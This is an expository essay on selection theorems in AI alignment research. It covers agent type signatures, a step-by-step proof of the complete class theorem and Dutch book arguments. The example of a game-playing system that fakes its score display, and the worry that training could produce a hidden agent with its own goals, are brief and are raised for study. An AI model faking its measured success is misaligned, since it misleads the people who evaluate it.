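# Selection theorems: what strong selection implies about agents and about systems that are not agents

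## What a selection theorem is and what it is meant to show

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what a system must be like, or will probably be like, if it has survived a process that keeps some systems and discards others. Examples of such processes are natural selection, market competition that bankrupts bad traders, and the training of a machine-learning model, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to improve its score. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) named the idea and proposed it as a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Many of the theorems are much older. They come from statistics, economics and control theory, and most were proved for other purposes.

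The programme starts from the question of what kind of thing a goal is. The usual answer in economics and AI is a utility function. Nearly every theorem in this area uses one, so the basics of utility functions come first.

Suppose a stallholder must decide in the morning whether to load her cart with ice cream or umbrellas. A probability distribution assigns each state of the world a number for how likely it is, and the numbers add up to 1: here 0.7 for a dry day and 0.3 for a wet one. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Say ice cream is worth 10 on a dry day and 2 on a wet one, and umbrellas 4 and 9. The expected utility of an action is its average utility, with each state weighted by its probability:

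EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Ice cream comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and umbrellas to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. An expected-utility maximiser loads ice cream, and would switch to umbrellas if the chance of rain rose above 6/13, about 46%.

Some choices can be made without a forecast. If hot soup is worth 3 on a dry day and 9 on a wet one, and umbrellas are worth at least as much in both kinds of weather and more in one, then umbrellas dominate soup. Wentworth treats "non-dominated" as a synonym for Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative does better in one state without doing worse in another. Much of the older theory shows that whoever avoids dominated options behaves like someone with probabilities and utilities. The complete class theorem, from statistical decision theory, is the cleanest result of this kind.

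### Utilities of what?

The stallholder's 10 and 2 leave open what the utility function takes as its input. If the numbers measure the day's takings, her utilities are over bet outcomes, because the cart is a wager on the weather. The so-called coherence theorems, which connect the avoidance of dominated or exploitable behaviour to probabilities and utilities, use inputs of this kind. (Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that any theorem deserves the name.) AI researchers more often define utility over complete states of the world, or over whole histories of such states. Those inputs would include the customers' wet hair and much else that the stallholder never sees.

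Human goals look different again. Wentworth suggests that people care about latent variables in their own world models, which are quantities they infer but never observe directly. For example, the stallholder may want her regulars to be happy. "Happy" is her own concept, which she judges from their faces and small talk, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle a bet on it.

The three answers differ on whether it matters to the stallholder that the umbrellas leak. If her utilities are over takings, the leaks don't matter as long as the money is in the till. If they are over world states, the leaks lower her utility even if she never hears about them. If she cares about her regulars' happiness, the effect depends on how well her concept of their happiness matches the actual people.

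*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021), by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, makes finer distinctions by separating the agent from its environment and classifying utility functions by their inputs. A paperclip maximiser values states of the environment. A game-playing system may value an observation, such as seeing a high score, which becomes a different goal from achieving that score once the system finds a way to fake the display. Their "happiness bot" values its own internal states, and their "twitch-bot" values the action of twitching, regardless of its consequences. Wentworth called this a better account than his own.

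In the follow-up post *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth (2021) complains that economists and AI researchers cite coherence theorems to justify utility functions and then apply those functions to inputs on which nobody can bet. Edouard Harris asked in a comment why this should matter, since one can always imagine the agent choosing among lotteries over such outcomes, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did in their treatment of expected utility. Wentworth replied that the probabilities in those lotteries have to come from outside the theorem, and so need not be the agent's own. He contrasted this with stock options, where an observer can calculate the market's probability for each future share price from the option prices.

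The complaint stems from a worry about triviality, since almost anything maximises something if there is enough freedom in choosing the inputs. Wentworth wants to know in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates an expected-utility maximiser and a rock does not. Answering that requires a theorem with definite conditions.

### Type signatures

Wentworth calls a full answer to these questions the type signature of an agent. He borrows the term from programming, where a type signature lists the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (adamk, 2022), an introduction to the programme, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which are different functions with the same signature because both take a real number and return a real number.

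The type signature of an agent has three parts. Representation covers the agent's high-level components and the mathematical objects that can stand for them. Interfaces are the inputs and outputs that connect those components to each other and to the environment. Embedding describes how this abstract description relates to the physical system that implements it.

In Wentworth's account of an expected-utility maximiser, the representation is a utility function and a probability distribution, both of which take as input bet outcomes that the environment fixes in advance. Observations come in and change the distribution by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The actions with the highest expected utility go out. As for embedding, the agent interacts with the world only through the bets, and the description fits the physical system by behavioural equivalence,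 meaning that the system acts as a maximiser would. In a description of this kind, called an as-if representation, nothing in the stallholder's brain has to correspond to the number 0.3.

Embedding is the weakest of the three entries, and the problem is an old one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as if it stood outside its environment, could model that environment in every detail, and never had to reason about its own parts. Real agents are made of the same stuff as everything around them. An account of embedding would have to identify which part of that stuff is the world model, and why.

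adamk gives an example of how a goal's signature can affect behaviour. A cleaning robot prefers a polished floor until it has polished one, then prefers the floor bare, so it applies and removes polish for ever. adamk attributed this to the robot's goal taking the current state of the room as an input. Wentworth corrected this diagnosis in a comment. A sound robot's goal may also take the state of the room as an input, but it outputs a number, which the robot acts to increase. The faulty robot's goal outputs an action or a preferred next state. No assignment of numbers can rank polished above bare and bare above polished, so only the faulty robot can get stuck in the loop.

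### (A → B) → A

In *(A → B) → A* (2018), Scott Garrabrant gives the most compact proposal for an agent's signature, the expression in the title, which he calls the type of agency. A is the set of available actions, B is the set of outcomes, and an arrow denotes a function. A → B is then a model that assigns an outcome to every action, and the whole expression describes something that takes in such a model and returns an action. The stallholder, for example, takes in "ice cream brings 7.6, umbrellas bring 5.5" and returns ice cream. Garrabrant notes that argmax, which finds where a function is largest, has this type when the outcomes are numbers.

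Mathematicians already had a closely related concept, the selection function. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) defines it as any function (X → R) → P(X), where X is the set of possible moves, R is the set of outcomes, and P(X) contains the sets of moves. The function returns all the moves an agent considers good in a given context, which allows for ties.

Garrabrant also reads the arrows as causes, so an agent's action happens *because of* its consequence. Wentworth explains that this doesn't require the future to act on the past, because the action depends on the agent's existing model of later events. That model can be wrong. As a commenter on Garrabrant's post observed, if f is the agent's model, t the true relation between actions and outcomes, and k the rule for choosing, then the agent aims at f(k(f)) and gets t(k(f)).

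A system can fit the notation without using its model, because a function may ignore its input. A stallholder who loads ice cream every morning, whatever the forecast, is an example. Some loss of information is also unavoidable. With two actions and two outcomes, there are 2² = 4 possible models but only two actions to return, so different models must sometimes lead to the same choice. It is also unclear whether the model has to be inside the agent. Quinn, in *Riffing on the agent type* (2022), distinguishes a reading on which A → B is the agent's belief from one on which it is how the world is arranged. Many systems fit the second reading. Garrabrant himself remarks that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, looks rather like (A → B) → A, since it converts information about how small changes in the parameters would affect the score into a change in the parameters.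 So a process that selects agents can have roughly the same signature as the agents it selects, which suggests that the signature is too coarse to distinguish agents from other systems. Wentworth offers it only as a starting point.

### The parts of a selection theorem

Wentworth defines a selection theorem, roughly, as a result about which agent type signatures selection will favour in some broad class of environments. Any candidate should therefore include a form of selection, a class of environments, and a constraint on whatever survives. A theorem usually assumes part of the type signature and derives another part, and the assumptions are often implicit.

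The coherence theorems, as adamk recasts them, are examples of selection theorems. Selection favours systems that gain the most of some resource, which must be measurable and interchangeable, like money. In the environments considered, every action is a bet that may use up some of the resource now and may return some later, depending on the state of the world. Each system is assumed to have a set of world states and a component, of any design, that chooses among bets. The resulting constraint is that the best such component is equivalent to an expected-utility maximiser. The probabilities are derived, but the bets and the resource are assumed. Following Wentworth, adamk considers this a defect, because a resource such as reproductive fitness is a label for something complicated, not a basic physical quantity.

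The class of environments is an easily overlooked premise of the theorem. It must be varied enough that every weakness hurts the agent's performance somewhere. A trader with absurd views about the price of tin will never lose money on them if nobody offers her a contract on tin. A wide variety of environments therefore makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, because anyone applying it has to show that the real setting contains all that variety. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) notes that no such theorem can establish that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

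Selection comes in two forms. A selection mechanism is an actual process, such as natural selection removing organisms that leave few offspring. A selection criterion is an abstract condition on survivors, such as not being dominated. Every mechanism implies a criterion, which is explicit in machine learning, where the programmer writes down the score, and implicit in evolution. But a criterion may have no mechanism that enforces it. Soup is a dominated option, for example, but that alone does not drive a soup-seller out of business. A theorem that relies on a criterion therefore also needs an argument that something in the world enforces it. It is also tempting to choose a criterion that already contains the conclusion.

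Wentworth accepts theorems of both kinds, including ones that don't mention selection and only describe optimal systems, or most of them. The Kelly criterion, a rule for betting, comes unusually close to describing a selection mechanism. Suppose bettors face a long series of independent bets and may stake up to their whole wealth each time. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth rate, with probability 1. Selection therefore leaves these bettors in place, but as Wentworth remarks in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), the result gives no philosophical reason for wanting logarithmic wealth.

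Leaving out the mechanism still has advantages. DragonGod, who reviewed Wentworth's post on the forum LessWrong, compares selection theorems to results about sorting. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison of two items has two possible answers, so no comparison-based method can sort every list in fewer than log₂(n!) steps, a number that grows like n log n. This limit holds for any programmer and any computer. The comparison makes selection theorems look a little easier to apply than they are, since it is usually obvious whether a program sorts by comparisons but seldom obvious whether an organism or a neural network faces the bets that a theorem requires.

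### Behaviour, structure and the word "agent"

Constraints can be behavioural or structural. A behavioural constraint is a conclusion about what the system does, such as "it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility". A machine that computes every expected utility and a table of ready-made answers can both satisfy it. A structural constraint is a conclusion about how the system is built, such as "it has a separate component that holds a world model, which the rest of the system consults". Structural constraints are more useful for predicting what a system will do in a new situation, but they are harder to prove. Evolution or training could always produce an odd design that works without the expected parts, so the realistic hope is for a result about most of the systems that selection finds. One of the main open questions of the programme is whether behaviour ever reveals structure.

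The two can be hard to tell apart. Wentworth reads his Gooder Regulator theorem, which repairs an older result about control systems, as showing that a well-selected regulator contains an explicit Bayesian world model. But he assumes the regulator's layout, including one component that must carry information forward to a later decision. The theorem derives only the content of that component. The structural conclusion therefore depends on a structural premise, and Wentworth calls the arrangement somewhat artificial.

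"Agent" also means less in many of these theorems than it does in ordinary speech. Nayebi proves that a system must have predictive internal structure to achieve low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable performance. His "agent" is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what has happened so far, and it need not choose actions for the sake of their predicted outcomes. Nayebi notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, and Leonard Savage's later one, show only that an agent who satisfies certain axioms behaves *as if* maximising expected utility. A theorem that assumes only a policy may well apply to systems that few people would call agents, and DragonGod wanted the programme to drop the word for that reason.

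### What Wentworth hoped to gain

When Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, drafted a summary of the post, Wentworth replied with a list of uses for selection theorems, starting with the study of human values. To learn what someone values from what she does, an observer has to assume something about how values lead to actions, because a strange purchase can reflect a strange taste or a mistake. In Wentworth's view, earlier work on value learning had mainly shown that the problem needs more assumptions, and some of the standard ones, such as that people have utility functions, are false. Because humans are products of natural selection, a theorem about what natural selection favours would support better assumptions about the form of human values and indicate how precise any approximation to them is likely to be.

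If evolution favours undominated behaviour, and undominated behaviour amounts to maximising expected utility, then people should be expected-utility maximisers, but they aren't. Wentworth accepts the form of this argument and blames hidden assumptions in the existing theorems, which he thinks are too strong for humans. This is a lenient response to a failed prediction, but it points to a specific problem. Many of the theorems leave no room for internal states that affect what a system prefers, and people plainly have such states.

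Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that theorems were the right source for a description of human preferences. He thought it might be better to choose the description's form based on what we want to use it for. Wentworth answered that the form we want may not fit the system. For example, if a predictive model's probabilities cluster around two distant values, a single best estimate will be misleading, however convenient it is. His reply seems right about descriptions that have to match something real in a person's head, but it doesn't show that selection theorems are the best way to find them.

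The other large hope concerns trained AI systems. Training might accidentally produce a system that contains an agent with its own goals. Wentworth wanted theorems that identify when this is likely, and what goals and world models such an agent would tend to have. He also wanted to know what to look for inside the system. Researchers can inspect every parameter of a neural network, but this is of limited use if they don't know what a goal would look like there. Shah thought it plausible that the programme would give a better picture of agency, but he was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI. He didn't expect any theorem to show that catastrophe follows merely from a system being intelligent.

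Wentworth expected each theorem to settle one narrow aspect of the type signature, and several theorems together to narrow the range of possible agents. He thought most of the core ideas would eventually merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps into a single one, though he did not make the programme's value depend on this. Thomas Kwa, reviewing the post a couple of years later, still found it valuable but had seen little research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field as it stood. LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Selection Theorems*, lists some twenty posts, several of which explain existing results. Nayebi's paper, which cites Wentworth and adopts his term, is a step towards the unification Wentworth had in mind, because it derives world models, memory and a kind of modularity from one argument about regret. It does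 not help answer the question about goals, because in Nayebi's theorems the tester supplies them.

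## The complete class theorem, step by step

Statisticians disagree about whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to the unknown quantity they are trying to estimate. Those who refuse still need a way to choose between methods, and a natural first step is to discard any method that another one beats. In the 1940s Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, found that under certain conditions, every remaining method is one that someone who assigns such probabilities could have chosen.

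Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, collected every method that is best on average under some probability distribution. He showed that for any method outside this collection, some method inside it does at least as well whatever the truth is. He developed the theory in a paper (1949) and a book (1950), both titled *Statistical Decision Functions*. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treated the case where everything is finite, which needs little more than geometry.

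### Losses, rules and risks

Suppose a gardener must decide each evening what to do with her seedlings. The night will be mild or frosty, and these are the two states. Her loss is the number of trays that die:

| Action | Mild night | Frost |
|---|---|---|
| A: leave them open | 0 | 4 |
| B: thick cover | 3 | 0 |
| C: thin sheet | 2 | 3 |

The thick cover overheats three trays on a mild night, and the thin sheet does not work very well in either kind of weather. Losses are utilities with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

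She may also observe something before she acts, such as a forecast. A function F(x|θ) gives the probability of each observation x in each state θ. A decision rule δ assigns an action to every possible observation, and the risk of the rule in a state is its average loss there:

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ F(x|θ) · L(θ, δ(x))

Without a forecast, a rule is just an action, and its risks are the two numbers in the table. F describes only how often the forecaster predicts frost when frost is coming, so the setup so far doesn't include a probability of frost.

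Domination works as it did in the umbrella and soup examples, except that lower risk is better, rather than higher utility. Statisticians call an undominated rule admissible. To compare rules that don't dominate each other, we have to weight the states. The weights come from a prior π, which is a probability distribution over the states. A rule δ is Bayes-optimal under π if no other rule has a lower average risk, Σ π(θ) · R(θ, δ).

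### Tossing a coin

Neither A nor B dominates the thin sheet, since A is worse in a frost and B is worse on a mild night. Suppose the gardener tosses a fair coin, leaving the seedlings open (A) on heads and using the thick cover (B) on tails. She then loses an average of 1.5 trays on a mild night (0 or 3) and 2 in a frost (4 or 0). The mixture's risks of (1.5, 2) are lower than the sheet's (2, 3) in both states, so it dominates the sheet.

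The thin sheet is also not the best choice under any prior. Let p be the probability of a mild night. The average losses, in trays, are 4 − 4p for leaving the seedlings open, 3p for the thick cover and 3 − p for the sheet. Leaving them open beats the sheet whenever p is above 1/3, and the thick cover beats it whenever p is below 3/4. Every p falls into at least one of those ranges. The sheet comes closest to the best action at p = 4/7, where the other two actions both lose about 1.71 trays on average and the sheet loses about 2.43.

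The coin argument assumes that the gardener can randomise and that she cares about her average loss. A creature or machine that can't randomise might have no option that does better than the sheet in both states. The average matters because, with the coin, she loses three trays on half of mild nights, which is worse than the two she would lose with the sheet. If losing three trays would ruin her, the number of trays is the wrong measure of her losses, and the coin may not beat the sheet on the right one.

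### The proof

Suppose there are k states, and finitely many observations and actions. A rule's risks in the k states form a point r = (r₁, …, r_k) in k-dimensional space. With two states, this is a point in the plane, and points further down and to the left are better. Let S be the set of points for all rules, including randomised ones.

S is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Using δ with probability λ and δ′ otherwise gives risk λR(θ, δ) + (1 − λ)R(θ, δ′) in each state θ. As λ varies from 0 to 1, the resulting risk points cover the whole segment between those of δ′ and δ.

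Now take an undominated rule, and let s be its point. Let Q be the set of all points that improve on s, with no coordinate higher and at least one lower. Q is convex too. It shares no point with S, because a rule with its point in Q would dominate the rule at s.

The separating hyperplane theorem applies to any two non-empty convex sets that don't overlap. It guarantees a flat boundary, a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, with one set on each side, though the sets may touch it. In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, w_k, not all zero, and a number c such that

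w · q ≤ c ≤ w · r for every q in Q and every r in S,

where w · r is short for w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k.

None of the weights can be negative. A point in Q remains an improvement on s however far we lower its risk in any state, so Q extends downwards without limit in every coordinate. If w₁ were negative, lowering q₁ far enough would push w · q above c, contradicting the inequality.

Points of Q lie as close to s as anyone likes, so w · s can't be more than c. But s also belongs to S, so w · s can't be less than c. Therefore w · s = c, and

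w · s ≤ w · r for every r in S.

Dividing the weights by their sum gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution π over the states. The last inequality then means that the undominated rule has the lowest average risk under π, which makes it Bayes-optimal.

A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by a rule inside it. To show that the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class, we start with any dominated rule. Among the points of S that are at least as good as this rule in every state, we pick a point with the smallest total risk. Such a point exists because in the finite case S is bounded and contains its own edges. Nothing dominates this point, since a dominating point would have an even smaller total. By the argument above, it is therefore Bayes-optimal, and it dominates the original rule. Someone who wants to avoid dominated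 rules can therefore consider only the Bayes-optimal ones.

### Zero weights

The converse holds if the prior gives every state a positive probability. No rule can then dominate a Bayes-optimal rule, because the dominating rule would have lower risk in some state and higher risk in none, and therefore a lower average risk. The argument fails if the prior gives some state zero probability. Suppose the gardener is certain that the night will be mild. Leaving the seedlings open, at (0, 4), and leaving them open and soaking wet, at (0, 6), are then both Bayes-optimal, even though the first dominates the second.

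Writers on the theorem often leave this out. *On Experiments* (2025) states that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Abram Demski's post *Complete Class* (2018), which brought the theorem to the attention of people working on the theory of AI agents, states the same equivalence. The soaked seedlings are a counterexample to it.

Demski's first version had a different error. He claimed that every undominated rule is optimal under a prior that gives every state positive probability, but the proof only shows that the weights are nonnegative, so some could be zero. A commenter, jessicata, gave a counterexample. Someone must announce a probability p that a coin will land heads, and her loss is (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Announcing 0 is undominated, because it is the only announcement with no loss when the coin lands tails. But if her prior gives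 heads a positive probability q, her best announcement is q, so 0 is optimal only under a prior that gives heads probability zero.

That game allows infinitely many announcements. Demski guessed that his original claim might still hold for a finite set of actions, but he didn't know how to prove it. It does hold, by an older theorem quoted in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021). Under that theorem, if there are finitely many states, and every rule is a mixture of rules from a single finite set, then each undominated rule is optimal under a prior that is positive everywhere. With finite actions and observations there are only finitely many unrandomised rules, so the second condition holds. S then has flat faces and sharp corners, so the boundary can always be tilted away from the axes. In the coin game, the possible announcements lie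 along a smooth curve that runs parallel to an axis at its end, so the boundary can't be tilted there.

So the equivalence is exact in the fully finite case, provided the prior gives every state positive probability. Rougier (2017) states it in this form for finitely many states in his lecture notes, *Statistical Decision Theory*, but the equivalence also needs the limit on the number of rules.

### How much the behaviour reveals

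Suppose the gardener buys a better thin sheet, C′, which loses one tray on a mild night and two in a frost, or (1, 2). No mixture of A and B dominates C′, because a mixture that loses an average of one tray on a mild night loses an average of about 2.67 in a frost. The theorem therefore guarantees that some prior makes C′ optimal.

The sheet's average loss is 2 − p. This is no more than 4 − 4p, the loss from leaving the seedlings open, as long as p is at most 2/3. It is no more than 3p, the loss under the thick cover, as long as p is at least 1/2. Someone who watches the gardener use the sheet can conclude that she acts like a person who puts the chance of a mild night between 1/2 and 2/3. There is no reason to pick one number in that range over another, or yet to think that she has a number in mind.

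The slopes of the boundary on either side of C′ set the ends of the range. Many lines can touch the set at a corner without cutting into it, and each line corresponds to a prior, but only one line can do so on a flat edge. If the gardener flipped a coin to choose between A and C′, the result would lie on the edge between them, and only the prior p = 2/3 would fit. An observer therefore learns the prior exactly only when the gardener is indifferent between two actions. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* draws the same distinction for statistical estimators. Some undominated estimators determine their prior, and each of the others is optimal under uncountably many priors.

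Undominated behaviour can also still be bad. Leaving the seedlings open every night is optimal for any p from 2/3 upwards, so it is undominated. But a gardener who follows this rule in a valley with frost every night loses four trays each time. The theorem guarantees that some prior makes her behaviour optimal, but not that this prior matches how often the valley has frost.

### Where updating comes in

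Suppose the gardener now gets a forecast that is right 80% of the time in both kinds of weather. With three actions and two possible forecasts, she has 3² = 9 unrandomised rules. If she leaves the seedlings open when the forecast is mild and uses the thick cover when the forecast is frost, her risks are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on mild nights and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on frosty nights. Both are lower than the risks of (1, 2) from using the good sheet every night, so that rule, which was undominated without a forecast, is now dominated.

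If she got the forecasts the wrong way round, covering the seedlings when it was going to be mild, her risks would be 2.4 and 3.2. The sensible rule dominates this one as well, so avoiding domination restricts how she responds to evidence. To see that the restriction amounts to Bayes' rule, write out the average risk of a rule under a prior and group the terms by observation:

Σₓ [ Σ_θ π(θ) · F(x|θ) · L(θ, δ(x)) ]

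The bracket for the forecast "frost" depends only on what the gardener does after that forecast, so she can minimise the whole sum by choosing the best action for each forecast separately. Dividing π(θ) · F(x|θ) by the total probability of x gives the posterior, the probability of each state after seeing x, and doesn't change which action is best. The best rule therefore takes, after each observation, the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. Rougier proves this for any finite set of actions and stresses how much easier it makes the problem, since a small search for each observation replaces a search through all possible rules.

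With a prior of 1/2, a forecast of frost raises the probability of frost to 0.8. The expected losses are then 3.2 for leaving the seedlings open, 0.6 for the thick cover and 1.8 for the good sheet. After a mild forecast, they are 0.8, 2.4 and 1.2 respectively. Choosing the lowest expected loss each time gives the sensible rule, which is to use the thick cover after a frost forecast and leave the seedlings open after a mild one.

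The same prior has to account for her responses to every forecast. Otherwise, an observer could explain each response by inventing a new opinion for it. Even so, the sensible rule is optimal for any prior probability of a mild night between 1/3 and 4/5, a wider range than the good sheet allowed without a forecast. The theorem compares complete plans as judged before seeing the forecast, so a gardener who follows a card on the shed door, "frost: thick cover; mild: leave open", satisfies it as well as one who revises her opinion every evening.

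### Infinitely many states

Many quantities that statisticians estimate can take any value on a line, so there are infinitely many states. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) traces how the link between undominated and Bayes-optimal rules weakens in this setting.

The standard example is a single measurement with a bell-shaped error, where the loss is the square of the mistake. Simply reporting the reading is undominated, but no prior makes it optimal. Any prior makes some values more plausible than others, and the best estimate moves towards them. If the errors have variance 1 and the prior is a bell curve around zero with variance K, the Bayes-optimal estimate is the reading multiplied by K/(K + 1). This approaches the reading itself as K grows, so reporting the reading is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules.

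Statisticians have repaired the theorem in several ways. In one version, every undominated rule is a limit of rules that are optimal under priors on finitely many states, provided that the loss has a suitable shape and every observation is possible in every state. Another version allows an improper prior that spreads weight evenly over the whole line. The total weight is then infinite, so the weights are no longer probabilities. The reading is optimal in this extended sense.

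Wald restricted the problem to cases where the states and the rules form compact sets and where losses and risks vary smoothly. Compact roughly means that a set doesn't run off to infinity or have missing edges. These conditions are strict enough to exclude the measurement example. Without some such condition, there may be no undominated rule. Duanmu and Roy give an example with a single state, where the possible actions are the numbers above 0 and up to 1, and the loss is the number chosen. Every choice is dominated, because choosing half that number would give a smaller loss.

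The converse does not hold for limits of Bayes-optimal rules, which can be dominated. Charles Stein showed that when three or more such quantities are estimated at once and the loss is the total squared error, another rule dominates the obvious one of reporting every reading, even though the obvious rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. Statisticians have known about this result for decades. Rougier observes that maximum likelihood, which recommends reporting the readings, is nevertheless still the most common method in large parts of applied statistics.

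Duanmu and colleagues found an equivalence that needs none of Wald's conditions. If the set of rules is convex, a rule is undominated exactly when it is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives every state a positive weight. That weight may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Their proof uses nonstandard analysis, the branch of logic that makes such numbers rigorous. In the coin game, let the probability of heads be an infinitesimal ε. Compared with announcing 0, announcing an ordinary number p adds p² − 2εp to the expected loss, which is positive for every ordinary p above zero. So 0 is the best ordinary announcement, even though the prior gives heads a positive weight.

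These complications probably don't matter much for organisms or machines, which have finitely many distinguishable inputs and outputs. An analyst can usually apply the finite theorem by dividing the environment into finitely many states. The prior is then a distribution over those states, so it depends on how the analyst divides the environment.

### What goes in and what comes out

To use Wald's result as a selection theorem, the user must supply the states, the possible observations and their probabilities in each state, the available rules, the freedom to randomise, and the loss. A rule survives selection if no other available rule dominates it. The theorem then gives a prior for which the surviving rule acts as if it updated that prior and minimised expected loss. This as-if representation constrains only behaviour. The proof does not depend on how the rule works internally, so the rule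 could belong to a device that nobody would call an agent.

The theorem assumes a loss function from the start, so it doesn't derive a utility function. Showing that selection produces systems with utilities requires a different argument. This limitation lends some support to Thornley's scepticism about coherence theorems.

The loss also affects what the prior means. Suppose trays lost in a frost count double, perhaps because frost kills the rarer plants. The three actions become (0, 8), (3, 0) and (1, 4). Every comparison within a state comes out as before, so the same rules are undominated. But the good sheet is now optimal for priors from 2/3 to 4/5, instead of 1/2 to 2/3. An observer who sees only the gardener's choices can't tell whether she thinks frost is likely or thinks it is terrible. Her choices fix only the product of probability and severity, which is the weight she gives to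 a loss in one state relative to a loss in the other. To separate the two, the observer must know how her losses compare across states, which domination doesn't test.

This limits how well the theorem can reveal what an evolved or trained system believes. In a laboratory, the experimenter may control the loss and can then infer a range of priors from the behaviour. In the wild, both the loss and the prior are unknown. A bird that flees from every shadow may overestimate the chance of a hawk, or it may flee because being caught is much worse than fleeing needlessly.

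### Demski's case for the theorem

Demski calls the complete class theorem a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than its rivals, meaning that it justifies probabilities by the results of actual decisions. The rival arguments are about people who would lose money in some series of bets or trades. He finds those arguments useful in practice but weak as foundations, because willingness to bet is not the same as belief, and the games are hypothetical. The complete class argument identifies a mistake by finding a better option in the decision someone actually faces. For example, the gardener with the bad thin sheet could choose differently and lose fewer trays on average, whatever the weather.

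He also sees that the theorem assumes too much to be a foundation for probability. For example, the function F already contains probabilities. He addresses this by making the observation part of the state. The two states, mild and frosty, become four, because each kind of night can come with either forecast. Each state now determines the forecast, so F contains only zeros and ones.

Demski is right that this can describe all the same situations, but the conclusion is much weaker, because dropping F removes the restriction on how the gardener responds to evidence. A gardener who gets the forecasts the wrong way round loses nothing on a frosty night with a mild forecast or on a mild night with a forecast of frost. Any other rule does worse in at least one of those two states, so no rule dominates hers. The prior now includes an opinion about the forecaster, and hers is the right rule for someone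 who thinks the forecaster is usually wrong. Any set of responses will pass as long as each one is undominated on its own, because a prior over all four states can set the odds of frost separately for each forecast.

The loss function is harder to remove from the assumptions. Demski sketches a way to start with only a ranking of the actions in each state and turn the rankings into numbers using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. jessicata pointed out that the lotteries in that theorem already involve probabilities. Demski replied that a later step could handle the lotteries by including the coin flips that decide them in the state, so that each state splits according to how the coins fall. He expected the theorem's independence axiom to follow from avoiding dominated rules, and thought he could drop its continuity axiom if he sometimes allowed infinite utilities. The post outlines this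 proof but does not write it out in full. Even if all of it works, the ranking within each state remains an assumption.

The most original part of the post is its reinterpretation of the states as people. This works because the proof needs only a list of positions from which to judge each rule, and never uses the fact that the states are possible conditions of the world. R(θ, δ) is then how badly policy δ turns out for person θ, an undominated policy is one that can't be improved for anyone without making it worse for somebody else, and the prior becomes a set of weights on people. Any such policy minimises a weighted sum of individual losses, which is close to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi used to defend utilitarianism. If the people have different beliefs about what they will observe, their weights change by Bayes' rule as the observations come in, so those who predict well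 gain influence. Demski takes this result from Andrew Critch's work on machines that serve several people at once.

The theorem does not determine the weights on people, just as it does not determine the weights on states. jessicata noted that it does not make people's weights equal, as most utilitarians would want, and Demski agreed that fairness has to come from outside the theorem. Another commenter, cousin_it, had reached a similar result for merging two agents with different utility functions and found that the theory did not help to choose the weights.

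jessicata's sharper objection was that the weights may play no part in how the decision comes about. In Nash bargaining, for example, two parties settle on the outcome with the largest product of their gains. The outcome is undominated, so there are weights under which it has the best weighted sum. But nobody knows the weights until the bargaining is over, and the parties never use them. She added that the same criticism applies to Bayesian accounts of a single agent, whose prior may likewise be something that an observer works out afterwards from what the agent did. Demski said that he basically agreed, and that he would like to know what the alternative to Bayesian decision theory would be.

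## Money pumps, Dutch books and what coherence theorems prove

Each of the arguments that Demski considered weaker foundations than Wald's theorem describes someone with incoherent opinions or preferences, and an opponent who exploits the incoherence to take her money. The lesson is that anyone who wants to keep her money should have probabilities, utilities, or both. AI researchers have often cited these arguments, along with some theorems about preferences, as reasons to expect a capable system to behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

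### Dutch books

Ann thinks her train has a 60% chance of being late and a 50% chance of being on time. She bets accordingly, so she will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if the train is late, and $5 for a ticket worth $10 if it is on time. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $11. Exactly one pays out, so she loses $1 whether or not the train is late. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, meaning a set of bets that someone accepts one by one but that together are certain to lose money.

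If Ann's numbers were 40% and 50%, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead, paying $9 and collecting $10. She is safe only if the numbers add up to 100%, and a bookmaker could use similar bets to exploit her if she broke the other axioms of probability. Conversely, if her opinions obey the axioms, any package of bets at her own prices has an average value of zero by her own probabilities. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative average, so there can be no Dutch book against her.

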